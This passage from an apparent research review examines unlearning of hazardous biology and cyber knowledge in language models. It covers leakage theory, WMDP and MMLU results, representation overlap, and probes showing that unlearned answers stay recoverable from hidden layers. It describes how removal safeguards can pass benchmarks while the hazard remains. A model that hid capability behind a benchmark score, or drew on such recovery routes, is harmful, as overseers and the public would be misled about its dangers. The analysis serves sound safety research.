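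Mutual information gives every bit the same weight, but harm may depend on a few of them. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, with four equally plausible options at each, and works only if every step is right. Someone who guesses every step has about one chance in a million of success. A model that supplies nine of the steps provides 18 of the 20 bits and raises the chance to 25%, and the last 2 bits raise it to 100%. Removing those 2 bits would cut the success rate of a single attempt by three-quarters, although an attacker who can easily test the result will try all four options.

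Leakage measures can allow for this with a *gain function*, which assigns a value to each combination of guess and truth. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) notes that this function can represent a particular attacker's objective. A developer could assign value only to a complete working procedure, much as Glukhov and colleagues count only dangerous answers, but would then need to know which facts an attacker lacks. Pointwise maximal leakage removes that requirement by taking the worst case over all gain functions, but it therefore treats an attacker who wants a trivial fact as seriously as one who wants a weapon.

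Some of what an attacker needs may be hands-on skill rather than facts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help people with little laboratory experience do laboratory work. The 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The tasks used a viral vector for gene therapy to model building a virus from its genetic sequence.

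Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. An unplanned later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average, and a larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

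The models gave useful instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning (assembling and copying DNA). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues contrast these results with benchmarks on which leading models outperformed experts. The participants used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. The trial is therefore better evidence of a gap between benchmark scores and practical help than of the size of the current risk.

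The funnel can account for some bits mattering more than others if A includes only the facts that make a practical difference. The guaranteed loss of benign knowledge cannot exceed H(A), so a shorter list of crucial facts means a smaller guaranteed loss. Skill that a model can't convey doesn't need to be removed. But some benign bits also matter more than others, and the few lost in removal could be the ones a gene therapist needs most.

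### Information that the benign data already support

A further objection is that the funnel counts too much as leakage. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) imagine a model trained on two reports of the same event, a *Washington Post* article used with permission and a *New York Times* article used without it. They argue that unlearning should remove the wording and details found only in the *Times* and keep the facts that the *Post* also reported. They call the part to remove *marginal information*.

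Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, define marginal information using a fair coin toss that decides whether the model receives an input from the retain set or from a mixture of the retain and forget sets. Marginal information is the mutual information between the toss and the model's output. If it is zero, nobody can tell from the output which source the input came from.

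Forgetting-MarI turns this into a training method. One term of its objective penalises differences between the model's average next-word predictions on retained text and on the mixture. Another keeps the predictions on retained text close to the original ones. In one test, GPT-2 Large, a small older model, had to forget three Harry Potter characters in turn. Afterwards it correctly predicted 13% to 15% of the words in sentences about them. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error that rises exponentially with log-loss, was 38.5. A common method that trains the model against the text to be forgotten while training it on the retained text led to similar accuracy on the characters, but a perplexity above 61,000.

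Xu, Ni and colleagues say that unlearning marginal information does not intrinsically conflict with preserving usefulness, which is true by definition. In terms of A and B, the closest counterpart of marginal information is I(A;Z|B), which is what the model reveals about the hazard to someone who already knows all the benign answers. This quantity is zero for a model that contains only B, and such a model loses no usefulness. In the example of two answers that agree 90% of the time, the funnel's measure of leakage for the same model is 0.531 bits.

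Ignoring information that also appears in the retain set makes sense for copyright, since a newspaper has no exclusive right to the facts it reports. But an attacker building a weapon doesn't care which document a fact came from. If textbooks in the retain set already cover the contents of a hazardous paper, the penalty in Forgetting-MarI falls to zero and the model keeps that information.

Xu and Strohmer's definition has another gap, because the observer sees the outputs without the inputs. Suppose the retain and forget sets both contain multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers spread evenly over four letters. A model that answers every question correctly gives each letter 25% of the time on either set. Its marginal information is zero, although it has forgotten nothing. Xu and Strohmer prove that low marginal information and good performance on retained data bring a model's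 outputs close to those of a retrained model. But this theorem also pools the outputs over all inputs, so it doesn't rule out such a model.

### Matching a model trained without the data

Xu and Strohmer proposed their measure partly because the usual standard, *retrain equivalence*, is hard to check. It requires the unlearned model to behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. An auditor normally doesn't have such a model, and unlearning is meant to avoid having to train one.

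Some methods cannot reliably meet the standard of matching a model retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study *local* methods, which adjust the weights using only gradients computed on the forget set. Their theorem is about linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two such models trained on the same data in different orders end up with slightly different weights. Each step of gradient ascent, a local method that raises the loss on the forget set, enlarges the part of this difference that affects predictions on the forget set. If each step makes it 10% larger, a difference of 0.01 grows to 1.17 after 50 steps. Models that far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

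Yu and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model in four stages, varying only when the model learned to refuse unsafe requests, and then unlearned the refusals with three local methods. Without the refusal stage, every copy would have had the same training, so the target of unlearning was the same for all of them. Yet in the largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on when the refusal stage came. Forgetting was usually slowest when it came last.

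In a smaller experiment, unlearning one phrasing of an unsafe answer made a second phrasing less likely than a refusal in only two of six training orders. A developer removing hazardous knowledge could therefore suppress the tested phrasing but leave the knowledge available in other phrasings. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also use retained text, such as RMU.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a limit on any unlearning method that has access only to the trained model and the forget set. For example, a learner that stores only the smallest number in its training data stores 3 whether the data are {3, 5} or {3, 9}. Retraining without the 3 would give 5 in the first case and 9 in the second, but the unlearning method has the same information in both cases, so it cannot match retraining in both.

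The model must therefore have memorised enough about the remaining data to reconstruct what retraining would produce. Radić and colleagues calculate a lower bound on this amount by adding up the new information in the models retrained for different deletion requests, then subtracting an allowance for error. In one case, an ordinary learner stores 10 bits about its training data, but exact unlearning of up to ten examples requires at least 100 bits. The bound doesn't rule out unlearning in large language models, which memorise a great deal, and it doesn't apply to a developer who still has the retained data.

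Neither result shows that removing hazardous knowledge must reduce useful capability. The results limit how closely certain methods can match a retrained model, and a retrained model may itself contain too much hazardous knowledge if the same facts appear in other documents. Failing to match the retrained model is a problem for hazard removal only if the difference leaves the model more dangerous or less useful.

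### Which conclusions of the funnel survive

The results on perfect erasure hold unchanged under maximal leakage, because maximal leakage is zero exactly when mutual information is zero. The lower bound on the loss also holds.

Because mutual information never exceeds maximal leakage, a developer who limits maximal leakage to ℓ bits must still lack at least I(A;B) − ℓ bits about B. The same limit is stricter when applied to maximal leakage than to mutual information. In the two-bit example, a publisher who sees only B can release 0.19 bits about it under a 0.1-bit limit on mutual information, but at most 0.09 bits under a 0.1-bit limit on maximal leakage.

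If we measure leakage by marginal information, the inequality still holds but no longer guarantees any loss, because the developer has agreed to leak the I(A;B) bits that benign knowledge implies.

Usable information changes the conclusions most. The lower bound can fail completely, as the example of the two primes shows, but only where the hazardous answer is hard to work out. When two answers tend to agree, anyone who learns the benign one can guess the hazardous one, so all 0.531 bits are usable and the conflict returns. The upper bound that filtering places on leakage also fails, because training can turn hints scattered across many harmless documents into an answer a novice can read.

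## How far hazardous and benign knowledge overlap inside models

Unlearning may damage useful knowledge because hazardous and benign facts overlap in *subject matter*, or because they overlap in the model's *representations*, meaning that the model uses the same activations and weights to process both. The overlap in subject matter, which I(A;B) measures in the funnel inequality, is the same for every model. The overlap in representations depends on how the developer trained the model.

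Two pieces of knowledge can be statistically related without sharing weights in a model, and vice versa. A model might store the two correlated answers from the earlier example in entirely separate weights. Deleting the weights for A would leave B intact, but anyone who asked for B could still guess A correctly 90% of the time. Another model might use the same weights for nerve agents and medieval history. Removing its knowledge of nerve agents would then damage its knowledge of medieval history, even though no one could infer anything about one subject from the other.

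This is the first point on which the rival views imply different measurements. Collateral damage should persist however a developer trains and edits the model if it comes mainly from overlap between the subjects themselves, but it should shrink as representations become less tangled and removal methods improve if those are the main causes.

### Unlearning on WMDP

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method of Li and colleagues, disrupts a model's activations h on forget texts by steering them towards a random direction u at one layer, and anchors them on retain texts:

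loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

Here h₀ stands for the original activations, c sets how far the forget activations should move, and α sets the weight of the anchoring term. Training changes only the weights in that layer and the two before it. The later layers never learned to use the direction u, so the model can no longer continue a hazardous text sensibly.

This objective does not separate hazardous from benign virology. If the two produce similar activations, the same weight changes will misdirect both, and the anchor protects only texts that resemble the retain set. This would explain the steep drop in virology and computer security performance that Li and colleagues saw in 2024.

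In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later applied RMU and two other unlearning methods to two models. The other methods were Representation Rerouting (RR), which also redirects activations, and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). The table gives the results, as percentages, from using WMDP's biology forget set.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | College biology | College medicine |
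|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.5 | 59.6 | 72.9 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | RMU | 30.9 | 56.9 | 60.4 | 44.3 |
| Mistral-7B | RR | 28.0 | 59.4 | 69.7 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B | ELM | 32.3 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 71.0 | 63.8 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 27.8 | 59.7 | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR | 29.2 | 53.7 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ELM | 56.7 | 60.9 | 68.8 | 60.1 |

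RMU lowered Mistral's college biology score by 12.5 points and Llama's by only 1.6. RR had the opposite pattern, lowering Mistral's score by 3.2 points and Llama's by 16.7. The subjects and the forget set were the same every time, so overlap in subject matter can't explain these differences. MMLU has only 144 college biology questions, so a gap of a few points is unreliable, but a gap of 10 or more is hard to attribute to chance. Zhu and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its effect on general tests, so other settings might have lowered biology scores less.

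A small drop in a broad average can hide a large loss in one subject. When Zhu and colleagues used RR to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral, with a forget set written by another language model, overall MMLU accuracy fell from 59.6% to 57.4%. Accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 66.0% to 33.7%, not far above guessing. Only 100 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions concern computer security, so if every question counts equally, that loss lowers the average by about 0.2 points.

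The same doubt applies to a stronger result. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. RMU reached 28.2% on WMDP cybersecurity and 57.5% on MMLU. But the 0.8-point drop in MMLU amounts to about 119 questions, more than the whole computer security section contains, so the model could have lost that subject completely or not at all and still have the same average.

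The method also makes a high average MMLU score easy to achieve. It groups the forget texts by topic and stores an average activation for each group. A small separate text encoder compares each query with the topics. If the query is similar enough to one of them, the method rotates the model's activations away from that topic. Otherwise, the original model answers unchanged. Most MMLU questions, such as those on history or algebra, should never trigger the rotation.

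In the method of Turani and colleagues, overlap matters in the encoder instead of the weights. They acknowledge that the encoder must be able to tell forget texts from retained ones, but a question about patching a security flaw may resemble the forget texts as closely as a question about exploiting it. They intend the method only for closed models, because the weights still contain everything the model knew.

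### Matched hazardous and benign questions

A more demanding test pairs each hazardous question with a benign one from the same narrow field. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, used 2,595 such pairs from a benchmark called ConceptGuard, keeping 519 for testing. The method, released in October 2026, tries to forget the hazard without touching the activations that the benign questions use:

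1. Run the benign training questions through the model and record the activations entering a chosen layer.
2. Find the few directions that contain most of the variation in these activations, for example 95% of it.
3. Change the layer's weights to suppress hazardous text, but let the change act only on the part of an activation that lies outside those directions.

If the columns of V are the protected directions, the method replaces a weight change ΔW with ΔW(I − VVᵀ). The layer's output is then unchanged for any benign activation made up entirely of protected directions. This guarantee covers only that layer and those directions, so the remaining 5% of the variation is unprotected.

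Ronchetti found that protecting benign knowledge left plenty of room for unlearning. In the attention layers chosen for editing, 95% of the benign variation occupied on average 8% of the available directions. In another part of the four models tested, however, the share rose from 4% with 10 benign questions to 16% with 100 and 27% with 500. A whole scientific field would presumably need more. Removing hazardous knowledge without damage also requires that knowledge to lie in the free directions, which the measurement doesn't show because it covers only benign knowledge.

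The results suggest that much of the hazardous knowledge was not separate from benign knowledge, at least in the layers Ronchetti edited. After the trained version of the method was applied, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of the hazardous test questions, down from 22.5%, and still complied with all the benign ones. But its accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing. SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused anything before the edit, still complied with nearly every hazardous question afterwards.

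Only Granite-4.2-3B lost a large part of its hazardous knowledge under this version. Its score fell from 38.4% to 28.1% on WMDP and from 52.4% to 32.3% on MMLU. Guessing yields 25% on both tests, and the model lost about three-quarters of its score above that level on each, so the removal was barely selective.

The benign half of the test missed this collapse because Ronchetti's "accuracy" on benign questions is the share that the model doesn't refuse, whether or not its answers are right. On this measure, Granite improved slightly, from 99.6% to 99.8%, while losing most of its general knowledge. The study shows that a developer can separate refusals on closely matched questions, but not that the same is possible for knowledge. It doesn't show that separating knowledge is impossible either, since the edits reached only the last quarter of the attention layers and Ronchetti didn't compare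 the method with RMU.

### Training models with different degrees of overlap

The studies above measure damage without controlling how much the models' representations of different subjects overlap. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) varied this overlap in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models of 254 million parameters on the same English Wikipedia articles, with biology making up about 3.7% of the text, so the overlap between the subjects themselves was the same for all six.

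Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from other knowledge using selective gradient masking, a training method that other researchers developed for removing capabilities. They set aside a small part of each layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units. Biology articles could change only the weights in this part. They switched this part off for a tenth of the other articles, so the model learned to work without it. They used this procedure for the final 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps in the six models, with ordinary training before that. Unlike the method's inventors, they didn't delete the biology part afterwards.

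The models' activations on biology and on unrelated articles moved further apart as the masking increased, according to three statistical measures of distance. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking. Activations on neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, also moved away from biology, but only about two-thirds as far.

The team then used RMU and two other methods to unlearn biology from every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the model's loss on biology, concentrating on words the model predicts confidently, while lowering the loss on retained text. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains only on retained text while pushing all the weights away from their original values. The table compares the models after biology loss had risen by 0.4 natural-log units per token, so the typical probability given to the correct next token had fallen by about a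 third.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects, ordinary model relative to the most separated ones | Effect on neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear pattern |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping error ranges | Same direction, with overlapping error ranges |

This is the best evidence so far that tangled representations cause part of the damage. When training kept biology apart, WGA caused roughly three-quarters less loss on the same unrelated subjects than it did in the ordinary model. In principle, all of the ordinary model's loss on those subjects may have been avoidable. The team stopped unlearning shortly after a model predicted biology worse than one trained without the biology articles, and up to that point the funnel inequality doesn't require any loss.

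Wybitul and colleagues note that the masking may have altered other properties of the models besides the overlap. In the RMU results, the model with 20% masking was an exception, doing about as well as the most separated models. RMU also did little damage to any of the models, so a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms.

The comparison is also limited because it measures each model against its own loss before unlearning. If masking made a model slightly worse at history during training, the comparison leaves out that decline. A developer deciding whether to train this way would need to know the total decline in usefulness, including any caused by keeping the subjects apart.

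The experiment also separated biology from subjects such as geography and culture, which is easier than separating dangerous virology from medical virology. Under WGA, separation helped as much on neighbouring subjects, which are closer to the real problem, as on unrelated ones, but its benefit on neighbouring subjects was uncertain under the other two methods. None of the three methods used text on the neighbouring subjects to protect them.

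### A limit for image generators

Wang and colleagues derived their limit on unlearning for image generators, where the task is to erase a concept such as "horse" but keep related ones such as "donkey". Each concept has a region of activation space, made up of the activations that lead to pictures of it. Their theorem, published in September 2026, states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

- κ is the share of the erased concept's region that overlaps with the regions of other concepts.
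- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the erased concept.
- γ is the average distance by which the edit moves activations on prompts for other concepts.
- L limits how much the probability of drawing a concept can change when the activations move by one unit.

The theorem assumes that the limit L exists, so a small movement of the activations cannot change the picture abruptly. Reducing a prompt's probability of producing a horse from near 1 to ε therefore requires moving its activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. The theorem also assumes that a successful edit moves every activation in the horse region by at least some minimum distance. If donkey prompts share part of that region, their activations must move too.

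The result depends mostly on the second assumption. It covers every prompt whose activation falls in the horse region, including donkey prompts, so it rules out an edit that affects horse prompts but not those donkey prompts. Such an edit is conceivable, because the theorem covers only a single layer, and two prompts with the same activation there may differ elsewhere in the model. Wang and colleagues checked six methods for erasing horses and found that they satisfy the assumption, but this doesn't show that every possible method must.

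The proof needs a further regularity condition to get from the share of the horse region that overlaps with other concepts to the share of other prompts that an edit affects. If horses overlap almost entirely with donkeys but with none of 98 other concepts, κ is close to 1, but an edit confined to the horse region would affect only about 1% of prompts about concepts other than horses. Moving an activation also does not always damage the picture, since a donkey's activation can shift and still produce a donkey.

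To test the predicted tradeoff, Wang and colleagues used thirteen methods to erase five concepts (four animals and castles) from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4. Averaged over the five concepts, no method both suppressed more than 90% of direct requests and preserved more than 80% of the pictures of related concepts. STEREO, an aggressive method, suppressed 99.8% of direct requests but preserved only 18% of the related pictures. Its damage grew with κ, and it preserved 32% of related pictures when erasing castles (κ about 0.27) but 2% when erasing dogs (κ about 0.89).

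Most of STEREO's damage was avoidable despite the overlap. Another method, SLD, suppressed direct requests about as well and preserved 59% of the related pictures. Indirect requests, such as a prompt for a jockey at a racetrack, also produced the erased concept less often with SLD (0.5% of the time) than with STEREO (3.5%). As with the biology results on Mistral and Llama, the choice of method made a large difference to the damage at similar levels of forgetting.

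The general mechanism in this work carries over to text. If an edit must move a whole region of activations, it will also move the activations of benign prompts that use that region. The numbers don't carry over, because Wang and colleagues tested only objects and left harmful content for others to study. A classifier can usually tell whether a picture contains a horse, but a dangerous answer may emerge only when several harmless-looking ones are combined.

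The value of κ also depends on the model. For the same concept, castles, the estimate was 0.27 in Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.72 in SDXL, a newer image generator. Within v1.4, it rose to 0.77 at an earlier step of generating the image. The theorem therefore describes how hard it is to edit an existing model, and a developer who trains the model differently may face a smaller κ.

### Invented facts and pretrained knowledge

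Many unlearning benchmarks use invented facts to avoid dangerous or private material. TOFU, for example, fine-tunes a model on biographies of fictional authors and then tests how well a method removes some of them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take both images and text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, they argue that invented facts are much easier to remove than knowledge from the original training.

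The first half of their argument is that a developer who has kept the weights from before the fine-tuning can restore them, which removes the invented facts and loses nothing relative to the original model. Restoring them would also remove anything useful that the fine-tuning had added, but the benchmark can exclude that loss.

Pretrained knowledge has no earlier weights to restore. Let g be the amount by which the score on the target knowledge must fall. Chew and colleagues prove that the score on other knowledge then falls by at least

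μg²/(2K²) − s·g/K

Here K is the most that the target score can change per unit of movement in the weights, so the weights must move by at least g/K. The constant s is the fastest rate at which the score for the other knowledge could improve at first, and μ measures how sharply that score bends downwards as the weights move away from their original values. The guaranteed loss is positive if the required movement is large enough for the downward bend to outweigh the initial improvement. When s is close to zero, forgetting twice as much at least quadruples the guaranteed loss.

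This result depends on the assumption that the downward bend applies in every direction the weights could move. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong. It is too strong for the present question because it rules out any change that would harm only the hazardous knowledge, and the two sides dispute whether such changes exist. The proof therefore explains how removing hazardous knowledge would harm benign knowledge if the two were entangled, but it can't show that pretrained knowledge is entangled in this way.

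Their experiments give some independent support. They compared real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones, under the same unlearning settings. The invented knowledge collapsed within the first pass over the training data, while the real knowledge declined much more slowly. This measures how fast a model forgets, not how much other knowledge it loses. But none of the nine methods removed real knowledge cleanly. The method that removed the most from LLaVA-1.5-7B cut multiple-choice accuracy on images of retained concepts from 72.3% to 48.5%, though it improved answers about retained concepts in some other formats.

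Success at removing invented facts is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on hazardous biology. Neither kind of overlap causes much difficulty with invented facts, because a fictional author's birthplace implies nothing about real literature and the model learned it only recently. Turani and colleagues tested their method mainly on TOFU, a benchmark of such facts, where it kept every Llama model's usefulness score within 0.01 of its starting value on a scale from 0 to 1. These tests don't measure how much virology a model would lose, but they can expose a bad method, and a comparison model that never saw the facts takes little compute to train.

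### How many concepts a neuron serves

Researchers long had reason to expect hazardous and benign knowledge to overlap inside language models, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, in which a model with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Under superposition, removing a weapons concept could damage the model's knowledge of an unrelated subject.

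In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the original evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. One of the best-known examples was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata found that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. The essay estimates that, when positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in language models have one main function. It presents the overall argument as a working hypothesis.

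Other studies support this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a few neurons can account for a model's behaviour as compactly as features extracted with a second, specially trained network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the most active 7.8% of neurons for each token in the relevant parts of one large model raised its loss by just 2.9%.

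*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested whether this holds more widely. It measured the share of neurons that 23 open models needed for each token, allowing each model the same 2.9% rise in loss. The share was 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. If two unrelated texts each used a random fifth of the neurons, one text would use only a fifth of the neurons that the other used. Chance overlap may therefore shrink as models grow. But the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, which gives a researcher far more to examine.

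Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) bears more directly on removal. It examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, which generally represented concepts related to that fact.

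A neuron with a single clear function can still serve both hazardous and benign knowledge. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John", which the model uses for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the fourth Gospel. Switching it off could impair the model's recall of both. Similarly, a neuron that represents viral proteins would presumably help the model answer both a vaccine designer and an attacker.

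The neuron findings therefore support the case for removing hazardous knowledge with little damage to other knowledge mainly when the subjects are far apart. They make it less likely that removing weapons knowledge must damage knowledge of geography or law. They also suggest that damage to neighbouring sciences is more likely, because a fact that depends on neurons for related concepts shares those neurons with other facts about the same concepts. Sceptics also doubt how widely the findings apply. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

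### A measurement that could settle the question

Researchers could separate the two kinds of overlap by applying the design of Wybitul and colleagues to real hazards. They would train several larger models on identical text, varying only how strongly training keeps hazardous biology apart from the rest. They would then unlearn the hazardous biology to the same level in each model and measure how much knowledge each model loses in the closest benign subjects, such as vaccine design and gene therapy.

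If hazardous knowledge is reduced only to the level of a model trained without any hazardous text, any loss of benign knowledge must come from the representations or the method, and it should shrink as the representations become more separate. The researchers would then reduce hazardous knowledge below that level. If the loss levelled off above zero, however separate the representations were and whichever method was used, that would be strong evidence that it comes from overlap between the subjects themselves. If it kept falling towards zero, the hazardous knowledge would be separable for practical purposes.

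The benign test would have to mark answers as right or wrong, since Granite's results show that a compliance rate gives little information. It should also compare every model with an ordinary one before unlearning, to include any usefulness lost during separated training. The test would need to be large, because measuring a score of about 70% to within one point either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 8,000 questions. With the same accuracy and confidence level, the 144 college biology questions in MMLU give a margin of about 7.5 points.

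Models with equal WMDP scores may still retain different amounts of hazardous knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

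## Whether unlearned knowledge is erased or only hidden

WMDP measures only which answers a model gives, so an unlearning method can lower a model's WMDP score to about 25% and barely change its MMLU score while the right answers remain in the activations or weights. The true leakage is then higher than the WMDP score suggests, and the tradeoff is favourable only for users who see only the model's outputs.

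A model can fail WMDP even though its activations still contain the answers, because its last step discards information. The output layer turns the numbers in the final hidden layer into a score for every possible next token. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If some combination of the hidden numbers raises every token's score by the same amount, the model could store the right answer in that combination without affecting its output. Answers in earlier layers are even easier to hide, because any later layer may discard them.

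### A signal that the output layer ignores

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, turn this idea into a theorem. It uses the following quantities:

- S is the meaning of the correct response, such as the answer to a question.
- C is the context, which consists of the prompt and any part of the response so far.
- R is the list of numbers in the final hidden layer.
- W is the output layer's table of weights. The token scores are WR + b, where b is a fixed list of offsets.
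- Z is the next token (not the whole model, as in earlier sections).
- v is a direction of length 1 in the space of hidden activations.

The theorem splits the hidden activations into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average of R, and μ_S is the average displacement along v when the correct response has meaning S. The remaining variation along v is ζ, which is normally distributed with mean zero and variance τ². ξ contains everything perpendicular to v. ε measures how much the output layer responds to v, in that a unit step along v changes all the token scores by the same amount to within ε.

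If ζ and ξ are independent of C and S, then, in natural-log units,

I(S;R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S;Z|C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

Var(μ_S) is the variance of μ_S. N(μ_S) is its *entropy power*, the variance of a bell curve with the same entropy. Var(μ_S) and N(μ_S) are equal if μ_S follows a bell curve.

The first bound treats μ_S as signal and ζ as noise, so the information in the hidden layer grows with the signal-to-noise ratio. The second holds because changing the answer moves the scores by at most ε times the change in μ_S, apart from the shift common to all of them. Suppose μ_S is normally distributed with variance 15, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01. The hidden layer then contains at least ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits about the answer, while the output reveals at most 0.0015 nats, or about 0.002 bits. If ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about the answer, however much information the hidden layer contains.

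As stated, the theorem compares unlike quantities, because only the output bound is conditioned on the context. A question with one right answer determines S, so I(S;Z|C) is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. In an ordinary network the context also determines R, so R cannot contain noise that is independent of the context. Leaving C out solves both problems. The same proof then shows that I(S;Z) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S), provided ζ and ξ are independent of S, which means that all the information about the answer lies along v.

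The hidden bound is also uninformative for multiple-choice questions, because with four possible answers μ_S takes at most four values and its entropy power is zero. A direct calculation still works. If the four values are −3, −1, 1 and 3 and τ is 0.25, a reader who picks the value nearest to the observed one is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The hidden layer therefore reveals nearly all of the 2 bits, while at ε = 0.01 the output reveals at most 0.0007 bits. So a model can keep the answer in a hidden layer while its output reveals almost nothing about it, but only experiments can show whether unlearned models do this.

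### Reading answers from the hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues trained *generative probes* to test whether unlearned knowledge was erased or only hidden. They froze each unlearned model and, for each hidden layer, trained a new output layer on that layer's activations, starting from a copy of the model's own output layer. They trained each probe on 80% of the forget set and tested whether it could answer the other 20%.

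On TOFU, the benchmark of fictional authors, almost every unlearning method left more information in the hidden layers than the outputs revealed. On MUSE-News, which tests whether a model can forget BBC news articles, the outputs after unlearning reproduced almost none of the articles' wording, but probes on several layers still recovered a significant amount. One question asked what year a television presenter had hosted Elton John's stag party. Models treated with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on the 28th layer recovered the right answer, 2005, for all three.

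For WMDP, the team rewrote the biology questions without answer options and had a language model grade the responses. Three methods that train directly against the forget-set text left almost no hazardous content in the outputs, yet the probes recovered a substantial amount. RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% and 42.5% for two of the others, but the new probes recovered substantially more from its hidden layers.

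Li and colleagues had recovered almost none of the unlearned knowledge from RMU models with linear probes. Their probe used the activations to choose among four options, so unlearning only had to disrupt that choice. The generative probe is also linear at each step, but it writes an answer token by token, and the model's layers process each new token together with the question. A linear probe may therefore be able to read an answer after its first word, even if no linear probe could read it at the end of the question.

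### Training a model against its probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues then used the probes for unlearning. Their method, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), trains probes on several layers to recover the forget set while training the model to make them fail. The model minimises

loss = L_forget + α · L_retain − β · L_probe

L_forget is low when the model is unlikely to produce the forget-set answers, and L_retain is low when the model predicts retained text well. L_probe is the average loss of the best available probes, so subtracting it lowers the total loss when the activations are hard for probes to read. The coefficients α and β weight the last two terms.

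PARS builds on NPO (negative preference optimisation), an older method that only makes the forget-set answers less likely. In the table comparing the two, a higher score means more leakage on forgotten material and more utility on retained material.

| Test | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, forgotten facts | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, forgotten facts within 64 sampled answers | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
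| TOFU, retained facts | 30.9 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| MUSE-News, forgotten facts | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News, forgotten facts within 64 sampled answers | 96.4 | 90.9 | 80.6 |
| MUSE-News, forgotten wording after further training | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News, retained facts | 55.2 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

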